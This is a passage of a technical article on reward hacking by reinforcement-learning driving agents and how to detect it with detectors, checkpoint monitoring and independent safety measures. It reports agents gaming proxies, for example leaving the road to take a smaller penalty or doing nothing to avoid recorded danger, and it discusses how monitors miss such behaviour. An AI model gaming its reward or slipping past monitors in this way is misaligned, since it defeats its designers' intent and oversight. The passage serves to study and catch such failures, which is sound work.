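| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Worst-case training, linear variant | −675 | −11,900 | 0.20 |

Worst-case training cut the largest possible loss by a factor of 73, but improved true reward by only three quarters as much as the older method. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how seriously one takes the worst case. When Liu and colleagues allowed only reward functions that weight the three known terms, the gap between the two methods shrank from thousands of standard deviations to less than one. Most of the danger the method guards against therefore comes from reward functions that a traffic engineer would not write.

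The method also depends heavily on $r$, which a designer rarely knows. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the base policy. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the other seven led to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues picked 0.3 because it had the best worst-case return. This rule doesn't require access to the true reward, and it worked here, but one success doesn't show that it will work for a driving agent.

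The worst-case weights can also help identify which reward term to examine. In the final traffic evaluation, most of the weight was on headway. While the linear variant was training, however, the weight on headway fell towards zero and acceleration dominated, so the term identified depends on the policy and on when the weights are measured.

### How well automatic detectors work

Software can also monitor training for signs of reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them on Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and purpose-built tasks, but not on driving. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of those episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

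In 1,000 such episodes, 213 would involve hacking. The detectors would catch 174 of these, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. Most alarms would be false if hacking were much rarer. If it occurred in 1% of episodes and the detectors erred at the same rates, they would catch eight cases in 1,000 episodes and raise about 60 false alarms. Shihab and colleagues can raise the share of correct alarms to 85–90%, but the detectors then catch only 65–70% of cases.

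The two most useful of the six detectors need the true reward as an input. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value. The other tracks the correlation between them over windows of 50 steps and raises an alarm when it falls by more than 0.5. Removing either detector lowers F1, a combined score for missed cases and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowers it by about 0.01 at most. In driving, someone would have to supply a stand-in for the true reward, and any faults in it would carry over to the detectors. An episode that ends in a crash within 50 steps would also be too short to fill one window of the correlation detector.

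Another detector flags unusual sequences of actions and works without the true reward. It might detect a new habit, but in a racing car an unusual sequence could equally be a well-controlled slide.

In the study, hacking appeared gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and on and off in 9%. A sudden change took only 10 to 20 episodes, so checkpoints thousands of episodes apart would show it only after it was complete. Shihab and colleagues used the detectors' own votes to label the 13,091 episodes that the experts hadn't seen, so patterns drawn from the full set are exploratory.

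### Monitoring an agent checkpoint by checkpoint

For a driving agent, a plain log is probably more useful than an automatic detector, as long as it records more than what the reward penalises. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes trials in the SMARTS driving simulator with a large penalty for collisions and a smaller one for lesser violations. Cars drove off the road to take the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. A log that recorded only collisions could have shown steady progress. The final version assigned the same cost of 10 to a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or leaving the route.

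The agents in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* found a similar gap at traffic lights, where they avoided the penalty by crossing through the oncoming lane. A count of penalised crossings would not have included these crossings.

The following procedure needs no special software:

1. Before training, choose a safety measure that the reward doesn't include. Off-track endings will do if the reward has no term for them, though better measures of danger exist.
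2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals. Run each one over the same routes and starting positions, with random exploration switched off, and run a trusted base policy over them too.
3. Record why every episode ended, in training as well as in these tests. The training log covers the gaps between checkpoints.
4. Plot the proxy and the safety measure at each checkpoint, with the base policy's values as fixed lines.
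5. Where the proxy improves and safety worsens, mark the checkpoint as suspect. If later checkpoints agree, date the onset to the earliest suspect one.
6. Replay drives from just before and after the onset, from the same starting positions, and add up the reward each one earned.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

The dating rule comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies it to language models. Its simple monitors sample three examples from each of 16 checkpoints. Three drives per checkpoint would be far too few for a driving policy, because if a car leaves the track in 10% of drives, a sample of three will include no departures 73% of the time. With 200 drives, the measured rate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate.

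Repeating the training matters because a single run without hacking could be luck. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), also about language models, notes that hacking can emerge earlier or later from one run to the next, and therefore reports the share of runs in which it occurs.

The table below shows an invented series of six checkpoints, each tested on the same 200 drives of at most 600 steps. The proxy is low cross-track error. The base policy, a conventional path follower, averages 0.35 m of error and leaves the track in 8% of the drives.

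| Checkpoint | Average error (m) | Average length (steps) | Finished | Off track | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 508 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 474 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 440 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 401 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 364 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 322 | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Error and episode length fall at every checkpoint, so someone who plotted only those two would pick checkpoint 6. Off-track endings fall with them until checkpoint 3 and then rise more than fivefold. (Runs that end early also distort both averages, which makes the last rows look better still.)

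The rise in failures from 6% to 10% at checkpoint 4 could be chance, since it is only eight extra failures in 200 drives. Checkpoint 5 confirms the rise, with 38 failures against 12 at checkpoint 3, so it began at checkpoint 4. Checkpoints 1 and 2 also leave the track more often than the base policy, but their cross-track error is higher too, which suggests a lack of skill. From checkpoint 4 onwards, the agent has lower cross-track error than the base policy but is less safe, which fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

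The reviewer would then replay drives from checkpoints 3 and 5. If the new failures cluster in bends where the reference line runs close to the edge, the line is the likely cause. If the failed drives earned more reward than the finished ones, the agent gains by ending early, and the termination rules need work. If they earned less but the average return still rose, the reward probably penalizes the risk too lightly. Scattered failures around the track combined with a falling return would suggest the learning had become unstable.

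Checkpoint 3 is the one to keep, but its 6% probably looks slightly better than its true performance because the reviewer picked it for that figure. A fresh set of drives gives a fairer estimate. Likewise, designers who tune the reward until the rate of off-track endings looks good need another safety measure that they didn't use in the tuning.

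## Reading cross-track error and episode length together

An average cross-track error covers only the stretch of road that the car drove. If two agents fail in different places, their averages cover different stretches, and the agent that fails sooner has often driven the easier one.

### Averages over unfinished runs

Suppose a 300 m route begins with a 60 m straight, and two policies drive it at 10 m/s. Policy A averages 0.10 m of cross-track error on the straight and crashes at the first bend. Policy B averages the same on the straight and 0.40 m on the remaining 240 m, and finishes the route.

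| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over the run | 0.10 m | 0.34 m |
| Run length | 6 s | 30 s |
| Average error on the first 60 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Distance covered | 60 m | 300 m |
| Ending | crash | arrival |

A looks better on the first two rows, although the two policies perform equally on the stretch of road they both drive, and A has never completed a bend. A may not have learned to corner, but if the agent also gets more reward by crashing early, training will push it towards A, and the numbers in both rows will improve.

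Something similar happened in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025). Salvi and Krovi trained a simulated four-wheeled robot to follow a lane marked with cones, and varied the spacing of the waypoints that defined the lane centre during training. The figures below are averages over five target speeds.

| Waypoint spacing (m) | Average path error (m) | Distance before leaving the track (m) |
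|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 21.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.163 | 21.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.185 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.186 | 21.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 22.2 |

The policies with the lowest error left the track soonest, and those with the highest error got furthest. Salvi and Krovi suggest that the lowest-error group failed at sharp corners which the highest-error group got round clumsily. That probably explains only part of the difference in error. If the two groups had been equally accurate over the first 21.1 m, the highest-error group would have needed an average error of about 0.74 m over its extra metre. The lane is only 1.3 m wide at its narrowest, so a car 0.74 m from the centre can already be outside it. The highest-error group was therefore probably less accurate on the shared road too. A plot of error against position on the track would show whether it was.

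The differences are much larger in Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*. They compared three controllers on a simulated three-lane highway, over 1,000 episodes each. An episode ended at a collision, when the car left the road, or after 400 steps. The deviation score combines the squared differences from a target speed and from the middle of the right-hand lane. These are the results in dense traffic:

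| Controller | Deviation score per step | Average steps | Episodes ending in failure | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 2.4 | 139 | 79% | 5.7 |
| Learned policy | 16.4 | 274 | 54% | 2.0 |
| Planner guided by the learned policy | 4.0 | 305 | 35% | 1.2 |

The conventional planner kept closest to its targets and failed most often. Fischer and colleagues describe its performance in dense traffic as slightly better than the guided planner's, but its score covers fewer than half as many steps. The conventional planner doesn't learn from a reward, so the bias comes entirely from the measurement. In light traffic, the guided planner had both the lowest deviation and the longest runs, so low deviation doesn't always come from failing early.

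Fischer and colleagues treat episodes with more steps as safer. This is right for their task because it has no finish line, so an episode is short only if it failed. On a route with a destination, a short episode can also mean that the car arrived quickly.

### What clinical trials do about missing patients

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients leave a trial early. *Comparing Missing Data Strategies for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons in Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Eijk and Lu, 2026) simulates trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease in which patients steadily lose physical function. A patient who leaves early has had less time to decline, so leaving early looks like a benefit if analysts compare each patient's last recorded decline.

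van Eijk and Lu gave their simulated patients a treatment that did nothing. A sound analysis should wrongly find a benefit in 2.5% of such trials. When data went missing at twice the rate among treated patients, comparing last recorded declines found a benefit in up to 27.6% of trials. Ranking every dropout below every patient who completed the trial caused the opposite bias. With half the rate of missing data among treated patients, it found a benefit in up to 37.8%. The only method that stayed near 2.5% throughout compared each pair of patients at the last visit they had in common.

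The equivalent for driving is to compare two agents over the road that both covered. On the first 60 m, A and B tie at 0.10 m. This removes A's false advantage but ignores A's crash. The trial method deals with deaths separately. The patient who lives longer wins the comparison, and physical function decides it only when survival can't. A reviewer could pair runs from the same starting position in the same way. The run that gets further before crashing wins, and if both finish, the one with the lower error wins, so B beats A.

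Comparing only the shared part discards data. In van Eijk and Lu's simulations, the chance of detecting a real benefit fell from 77.6% to 70.7% as more measurements went missing. In the driving example, the first 60 m don't show how either policy corners. In a simulator, unlike in a trial, the reviewer can fix this by starting both policies just before the bend, or beyond it, and measuring them there.

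Keeping only the finished runs is no better. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a similar problem, "truncation by death". If a treatment affects who survives, the survivors in the two groups may be different kinds of people, so a difference in their outcomes may not be due to the treatment. Similarly, an agent that finishes only the easy routes will have a low average error and a short average time on those routes.

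*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a study of safety systems for autonomous vehicles, measures completion time only on drives that reach the end without violating a safety constraint, so a crash can't be mistaken for a fast run. Because this measure, like lap time, leaves out failures, readers also need the study's collision and completion rates. Comparing times only on routes that both agents finished would also keep an agent from looking faster because it finished only the easy ones.

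Salvi and Krovi tried another correction, dividing the sum of the average path error and average speed error by the distance driven. Applied to path error alone, this gives A 0.10/60 = 0.0017 and B 0.34/300 = 0.0011, so B's lower score puts it ahead. But a policy that crashed at the same bend after averaging 0.05 m would score 0.0008 and beat them both. Applied to the averages of Salvi and Krovi's own groups, the correction still puts the 0.5 m group ahead of the 0.1 m group, by 0.0121 to 0.0130, because the distances differ by only 5% and the summed errors by 12%.

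### Averaging by time or by distance

Even a finished run can have a misleading average. The usual formula gives every step the same weight, so the places where the car drives slowly count for more. Suppose a car drives 100 m of straight at 5 m/s with 0.05 m of error, then a 20 m bend at 10 m/s with 0.80 m. It spends 20 seconds on the straight and 2 in the bend. The average is

$$\frac{20\times 0.05 + 2\times 0.80}{22} \approx 0.12\text{ m by time}, \qquad \frac{100\times 0.05 + 20\times 0.80}{120} = 0.175\text{ m by distance}.$$

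If the car slows to 2.5 m/s on the straight, the time-averaged error falls to 0.09 m, although the car takes the bend as badly as before. Stopping for a minute on the straight, with its error there unchanged, would lower the time-averaged error to 0.07 m. The distance-averaged error stays at 0.175 m in both cases.

To average by distance, multiply each step's error by the distance covered in that step, add up the results and divide by the total distance:

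$$\bar e_{\text{distance}} = \frac{\sum_t |e_t|\,v_t\,\Delta t}{\sum_t v_t\,\Delta t},$$

where $v_t$ is the speed and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a related measure, a cumulative lateral error weighted by speed. The weighting stops an agent from diluting its error by driving slowly. A running total, however, needs the division as well, or it will favour early crashes even more than an average does. Policy A's total would be 6, and policy B's would be 102.

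"Normalised by distance" can therefore mean several things. *Deep Deterministic Path Following* (Hess and Ljungbergh, 2021) plots average error "normalized with the travelled path length" during training. This could be error averaged over distance, or error averaged over time and then divided by the path length, as in Salvi and Krovi's correction. The first ranks A ahead of B and the second reverses the order, so a paper should print the formula it uses.

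Averaging by distance doesn't correct for unfinished runs, and it still hides brief, large errors. In the example, the car is 0.80 m off its path throughout the bend, which may be enough to put a wheel over the edge.

### When the nearest point is on another part of the route

Cross-track error is the car's distance from the nearest point on the reference path, wherever on the route that point lies. If two stretches of the route run close together, a car can cross from one to the other with little error and skip the part of the route between them.

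A model-car track might have two parallel legs, each 10 m long and 1 m apart, joined by a half-circle at the far end, for a total route of about 21.6 m. Suppose a car drives 2 m up the first leg, crosses the gap, and drives 2 m down the second leg to the finish. It is never more than 0.5 m from the nearest part of the path, and its average error over the 5 m it drives is 0.05 m, if we ignore the rounding of its turns. It has skipped 81% of the route, yet a progress measure that also uses the nearest point would read 100%. On a figure-of-eight, where the route crosses itself, a car could turn at the crossing and skip a whole loop with even less error.

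There are several ways to catch this:

- **Log the position of the nearest point along the route.** In the example, it jumps from about 2 m to 19.6 m in a single step. In normal driving, it advances by roughly the distance the car has just covered.
- **Require the car to pass checkpoints in order.** *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026), which uses a microscopic robot to push a cell along a curve, measures the cell's error against the current segment only and counts a run as successful once the cell has advanced through a set number of waypoints.
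- **Compare progress with a reference drive.** Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measure sideways error to the nearest point of a recorded human drive. They also measure how far ahead of or behind the human the agent is along that route, and a shortcut would appear there as a sudden lead. Their scenes last only nine seconds, which leaves little room for a long one.

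Salvi and Krovi avoid the nearest-point problem on their own figure-of-eight track by adding up the distance the robot has driven and looking up the point that far along the path. However, this method can register an error even when the robot is exactly on the line. A robot that weaves slightly and drives 2% further than the path will be about 0.4 m behind its reference point after 20 m. The mismatch tends to grow with distance, so it may also have added to the higher errors of the policies that drove furthest.

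### Telling the four explanations apart

A low average error and a short run can come from a clean, fast drive, an early crash, a shortcut or a deliberate stop. Five further pieces of evidence usually separate them:

| Evidence | Clean, fast run | Early crash | Shortcut | Deliberate stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for ending | Arrival | Collision or leaving the track | Usually arrival | Rule against low speed |
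| Distance covered | Close to the length of the route | Well short of it | Slightly short if the car cut corners, far short if it skipped a stretch | Well short of it |
| Error by position on the route | Low throughout, including bends | Low until the data stop, often at a bend | High at the same bends in every run, or a jump in position | Low, with many steps in one place |
| Peak error | Small | Often large in the last few steps | Large where the car left the path | Small |
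| Completion rate | High | Low | High, unless the simulator checks the route in order | Low |

A stopped car produces a short episode only if a rule ends the episode when the car stands still. Without that rule, the episode lasts until the time limit, so low cross-track error comes with a long episode instead.

It is best to classify each run separately and then count the types, because an agent that crashes in some runs and parks in others has two faults. Distance should be measured from the car's own motion, because progress along the route hides the shortcut in the model-car example. Error by position is best reported by dividing the route into sections of equal length, averaging the error within each one, and printing the number of runs that reached it, so that readers can tell a section that only 12 of 100 runs reached from one that all of them drove.

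Runs that end for external reasons, such as a simulator failure, need their own category. The shared-road comparison is appropriate for these runs because the agent's driving didn't end them. A crash is part of the agent's performance and should always count against it.

The table does not reveal the danger in one case. If the reference path runs close to the road edge, as a racing line does, a car that follows it perfectly will match the first column in every row. Detecting the danger then requires measuring the car's distance to the edge.

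### What studies publish

Delavari and colleagues surveyed CARLA research and found 95 different evaluation measures. Their table of the most common ones lists 14 papers under lane deviation. Eight of these appear under neither success rate nor route completion, and five of those eight don't appear under collisions or infractions either. One of the five is listed under both lane deviation and completion time, the combination that favours policy A. The table gives representative papers for each measure, so some of the eight may report success rate or route completion without being listed there.

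Other studies report enough information to avoid the problem. *CORAL* (2026), which trains an agent for urban driving, ends each test episode when the vehicle arrives, collides, gets stuck, or runs out of time. It reports success and collision rates alongside average lateral deviation, and its separate category for stuck vehicles would reveal an agent that parks.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TADPO*, provide rare evidence from a full-sized vehicle, a two-tonne off-road machine driven by a policy that they trained in simulation. They print error next to completion and speed:

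| Test | Average cross-track error (m) | Completion | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m course at high speed | 0.45 | 100% | 3.41 |
| 120 m course with traffic barrels, 12 runs | 1.50 | 71% | 2.29 |

The error was higher on the second course because the vehicle correctly left its path to avoid the barrels and then returned. A vehicle with 0.1 m of error there might have driven straight into them. But completion in this table means average progress towards the goal, and Wu and colleagues replaced success rate with cross-track error when they moved from simulation to the real vehicle. A figure of 71% could therefore mean that all 12 runs ended about two thirds of the way along, or that eight finished and four ended almost at once. These problems would need different fixes, and a list of how each run ended would show which had happened.

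A completed route can still include collisions and other infractions. *TrajWAM* (2026), a driving system built on a vision-language model, reached its destination on 190 of 220 test routes, or 86%. It committed infractions on 24 of those 190, including nine route deviations and eight collisions with vehicles. The other 166, or 75% of all runs, were clean by the study's definition, which ignores driving too slowly. Cornelisse and colleagues likewise count a route as completed even if the agent hit something, but give the agent a score of 1 only if it arrived without colliding or leaving the road. A reviewer should therefore ask whether "completed" includes runs with a collision.

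### When the numbers do mean good driving

Low cross-track error and short episodes are good signs if the agent finished the whole route without infractions and the reference path left it enough room. In that case, lower error means more accurate steering, and a shorter episode means higher speed, which is an improvement as long as the speed suits the road.

A quick check is to split each run's duration into distance and speed. Policy A's run lasts a fifth as long as B's, but both drive at 10 m/s, so A's run is shorter only because it covered less of the road. If A had covered all 300 m in 25 seconds, it would have averaged 12 m/s, and the shorter run would have been a real improvement.

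Hess and Ljungbergh's results pass most of these tests. Their agent steered a simulated car along ten randomly generated paths, each about 400 m long, and completed all of them with an average error of 0.115 m. They also report the peak error for each path, which ranks the paths differently from the mean error. The path with the highest peak, 0.64 m, had a mean error of 0.113 m, slightly below the average, while one of the two paths with the highest mean, 0.141 m, had a peak of only 0.32 m.

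Their low average cross-track error therefore comes from accurate path following, not from unfinished runs. The runs don't establish that the agent drove safely, because the simulation had no traffic and used a simple vehicle model that can't skid. Ten successes are also too few to rule out frequent failure. An agent that failed on a quarter of such paths would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a reviewer would need about 300 runs without a failure.

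## Measuring danger directly

Cross-track error leaves out the width of the car, the other vehicles on the road and the grip of the tyres, so a car can follow its path almost perfectly and still be close to a crash. Edge clearance accounts for the car's width, time to collision for other vehicles, and sideways acceleration for the demand on tyre grip. A simulator already has the positions, speeds and outlines needed to calculate all three.

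### Edge clearance and the rear wheels

Edge clearance is the smallest distance between any part of the car and the edge of its lane or track. Take a straight lane of width $w$ and a car of width $b$ and length $\ell$, with its middle a distance $|e|$ from the lane centre and a heading error of $\psi_e$. The clearance is

$$c = \frac{w}{2} - |e| - \frac{1}{2}\left(b\cos\psi_e + \ell\,|\sin\psi_e|\right),$$

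and a negative value means that part of the car is over the line.

A car 1.9 m wide, centred and straight in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m to spare on each side. A cross-track error of 0.4 m halves the space on one side. If the car is 4.5 m long, turning it 10 degrees from the lane's direction takes up almost as much space (0.38 m) on each side, even with its middle on the lane centre.

In a bend, the rear wheels follow a tighter line than the front ones. At low speed the rear wheels roll in the direction the car points, so the radius of the rear axle's arc, the wheelbase $L$ and the radius of the front axle's arc form a right-angled triangle. If the middle of the front axle follows an arc of radius $R_f$, the rear axle therefore runs further inside by

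$$R_f - \sqrt{R_f^2 - L^2}.$$

With a radius of 10 m and a wheelbase of 2.9 m, the rear axle runs 0.43 m inside the path of the front axle. If the front axle is also 0.4 m inside the lane centre, the clearance at the inside rear wheel is $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.43 = -0.03$ m, so the wheel is just over the line. The reported cross-track error, measured at the front axle, would be only 0.4 m.

Measuring from the rear axle moves the problem to the front of the car. If the rear axle follows a lane centre of 10 m radius exactly, and the bodywork extends 0.9 m ahead of the front axle, the outer front corner comes within 0.16 m of the lane edge. The cross-track error is zero throughout. (The rear axle takes a few metres to settle into its tighter line, and at higher speeds tyre slip carries it outwards again.)

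Edge clearance doesn't account for speed or other road users. A gap of 0.2 m is normal when parking but alarming at 100 km/h, and moving over to give a cyclist room is good driving even though it reduces clearance. The minimum clearance also doesn't show how much of the drive the car spent near the edge, so it helps to report the share of distance driven below a chosen clearance.

### Time to collision

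For a car following another in the same lane, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v}.$$

A 12 m gap closing at 8 m/s disappears in 1.5 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes that time as a common threshold for a conflict. The danger depends on how soon the car behind reacts. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger, gives formulas for the least braking and the least sideways acceleration that would avoid the collision. The table applies them to two 1.9 m wide cars in line, with the front car holding its speed.

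| | Reacts at once | Reacts after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 12 | 4 |
| Time to collision (s) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Braking needed (m/s²) | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Sideways acceleration needed to steer clear (m/s²) | 1.7 | 15.2 |

A driver who reacts at once can brake fairly gently. After a second's delay, the car needs roughly the hardest braking possible on dry tarmac, and no ordinary road car could steer clear. Closing speed matters too. A 30 m gap closing at 20 m/s also gives 1.5 seconds, but the car must brake at 6.7 m/s² even if it reacts at once.

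Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept moving as they are now. A car 2 m behind another, with both travelling at 30 m/s, therefore has an infinite time to collision, although it will hit the car in front if that car brakes hard.

The formula also misses sideways conflicts. Two cars side by side at 25 m/s in neighbouring lanes, 0.6 m apart, with one drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, will touch in 1.2 seconds. The formula detects no conflict because the cars are in different lanes and neither is gaining on the other. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) points out that the formula misses sideswipes, and *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts conflicts on freeways, uses a separate measure for them.

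A two-dimensional time-to-collision fixes much of this problem. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) divides the distance between the two cars' outlines, measured along the direction of their relative motion, by their relative speed. For the drifting car, this gives the correct 1.2 seconds. Salah and colleagues cite research in which the one-dimensional value differed from a higher-dimensional one by about 20%, even at values below 1.5 seconds.

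Even the two-dimensional version returns infinity if the predicted outlines miss each other by 10 cm. In crossing traffic, such near misses can be caught by post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. If a car clears a crossing 0.6 seconds before a cyclist arrives, the value is 0.6 seconds. It is known only once the second road user arrives, which is too late for a warning, but a reviewer can still use it on recorded runs.

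Short episodes can also distort these measures. One common summary adds up the time a car spends below a threshold. Suppose one agent crashes 6 seconds into its run after spending 1 second below the threshold, while another drives for 60 seconds and spends 3 seconds below it. The crashing agent has the lower total, but it was in danger for 17% of its run, compared with 5% for the other. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* notes that dividing by the duration removes the dependence on episode length.

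### Sideways acceleration

Sideways acceleration in a bend is $v^2/R$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $R$ is the radius of its path. Comparing this with the maximum the tyres can supply shows how much grip the car has in reserve. A bend that requires 4 m/s² uses half the available grip if the limit is 8 m/s², but requires more than the tyres can supply on a slippery surface with a limit of 3 m/s².

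Sideways acceleration does not indicate where the car is on the road. In the earlier example of cutting a right-angled bend, the centred car and the car on the widest arc both corner at 4 m/s², but only the centred car has any room for error. A car that runs straight off the road at the bend has a sideways acceleration of zero.

Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is valid in every situation. A driving agent needs at least one measure for the road edge and one for other traffic, along with a record of what it hit and how hard.

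### How often, how hard and whom the car hits

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained twelve kinds of agent in CARLA and recorded the speed at impact as well as the number of collisions. These are the test results for five of them, averaged over three training runs and ten routes:

| Agent | Success rate | Collisions per run | Speed at impact (km/h) | Distance driven (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
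| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 | 187 |
| Chen-SAC | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 | 162 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 | 138 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 0.60 | 6.05 | 128 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

Chen-SAC had the second-highest success rate but the highest collision speed of all twelve agents. VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO had the same success rate, but ChatScene-PPO collided six times as often. DriveVLM-RL collided twice as often as VLM-RL but at about a sixth of the speed.

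Speed at impact deserves its own column because harm rises steeply with it. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* cites a rule of thumb for collisions between two vehicles in which the chance of a death is

$$P \approx \left(\frac{\Delta v}{31.74\text{ m/s}}\right)^4,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the car's speed during the collision. Doubling $\Delta v$ makes a death 16 times as likely. The rule doesn't cover pedestrians, who are at risk at much lower speeds.

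The comparison between DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL is based on about six and three collisions, respectively. The variation between training runs implies that one copy of DriveVLM-RL averaged about 5 km/h at impact and the other two close to zero. The table gives agents that never collided an impact speed of zero, so runs without collisions may have lowered the average. The evidence is stronger from tests in four unfamiliar towns, where DriveVLM-RL had the lowest impact speed every time, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for both VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO. However, it reached its destination on only 6% of those routes, compared with 14% for ChatScene-PPO.

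TIRL-SAC shows why collisions should be measured per unit of distance. Its reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it learned to barely move. During training it had a collision in 8% of episodes, compared with 19% for DriveVLM-RL, so it looks safer. But it drove only 14 m per episode and had 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6 for DriveVLM-RL. Measuring collisions per unit of time would have shown the problem less clearly. VLM-SR, which also barely moved, averaging 1.5 km/h, had the fewest collisions per 1,000 steps of all twelve agents.

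The collision rate also depends on how it is averaged. If no episode had more than one collision, dividing total collisions by total distance would give about 6 per kilometre for TIRL-SAC and 0.14 for DriveVLM-RL. Huang and colleagues' figures are much higher, perhaps because they average rates from separate stretches of driving, where one crash after 5 m counts as 200 per kilometre. Using totals avoids this. The resulting distance per collision can also be compared with the distance over which the reward earned offsets one crash, which is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

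A total collision count still doesn't show who was hit. Huang and colleagues retrained three agents without a collision penalty. VLM-RL had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles but the most collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It had 608 of these during training, compared with 476 for DriveVLM-RL. VLM-RL's reward used a fixed description of two cars colliding as the outcome to avoid, which may explain the difference.

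### Near-edge driving and clean completions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, counted how often agents in a simple racing game drove near the edge or left the track. They compared the default reward with one that raised the penalty for this from 1 to 200, gave more for reaching new parts of the track and allowed longer training episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes, an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, produced these counts:

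| Reward | Off-track events | Near-edge events | Total driving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 721 | 5,323 | 1,654 |
| Higher risk penalty | 5 | 3,177 | 3,706 |

The new reward cut near-edge events by 40%. Because the agent also survived more than twice as long, the number of near-edge events per second fell by 73%.

An agent trained under the new reward with DQN, another standard algorithm, got the best scores in the study. It never left the track and had only 42 near-edge events. When Wu and colleagues checked its actions, they found that it had chosen "no action" at every step, which means that an agent that did nothing had fewer recorded dangerous events than one that could drive.

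Counting an episode as a success only if the agent finishes without a violation excludes unsafe arrivals. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models as agents that walk along the pavements of a simulated city. The agents reached their destination in 94.4% of episodes, but they did so without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation in only 0.7% of episodes.

Most of the collisions in *RT-SAFE* happened while the agent was still choosing its next action. When Xu and colleagues paused the simulated city during these decisions, collisions in the hardest setting fell from 40.7 to 3.3 per episode and clean completions rose from 0.7% to 19.8%. The success rate hardly changed (94.1% against 91.3%). These agents are not cars, and most were not trained on the benchmark's safety events, so the result isn't evidence of reward hacking. But it does suggest checking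 whether a driving simulator pauses while the policy computes its next action, since traffic on a real road keeps moving.

### Keeping one measure out of the reward

It is tempting to add each of these measures to the reward, but each then becomes a proxy that the agent can exploit:

- **Edge clearance:** the agent can hold the lane centre when it should move over for a cyclist.
- **One-dimensional time to collision:** it can swerve into the next lane, where the formula no longer registers the other car.
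- **Sideways acceleration:** it can crawl through bends, or fail to turn.
- **Speed at impact:** it can accept frequent bumps at walking pace.
- **Distance between collisions:** it can favour long, empty roads, if it has a choice of route.

As with checkpoint monitoring, at least one measure should therefore stay out of both the reward and its tuning. The near-edge count in the racing game is not independent in this way, because the new reward penalised near-edge driving directly. Likewise, a team that tunes its agent to the score of the driving benchmark NAVSIM, which includes time to collision, can no longer use that measure as an independent check.

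The measure kept out of the reward also has to differ from the ones in it. In the straight lane above, a car pointing straight ahead has an edge clearance of 0.8 m minus its cross-track error. If the reward already penalises distance from the lane centre, edge clearance adds information only in bends, when the car is at an angle to the lane, or where the reference path leaves the centre. Two-dimensional time to collision would be a better independent check for an agent trained on that reward, provided there is other traffic.

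### Evidence from public roads

For years, the best-known safety figure for self-driving cars on public roads was miles per disengagement, the average distance between times when the software switched off or a test driver took over. California required companies to report disengagements. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* criticizes the figure for ignoring how difficult the driving was, which software version was running and how bad the outcome would have been without the takeover.

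Miles per disengagement also depends on the test driver. Suppose a cautious driver takes over 20 times in 10,000 miles and prevents every collision, while a relaxed driver takes over twice in the same distance and has one collision. The relaxed driver's car scores better, with 5,000 miles per disengagement against 500. Looking at miles per collision as well helps, but neither figure measures how severe a crash is.

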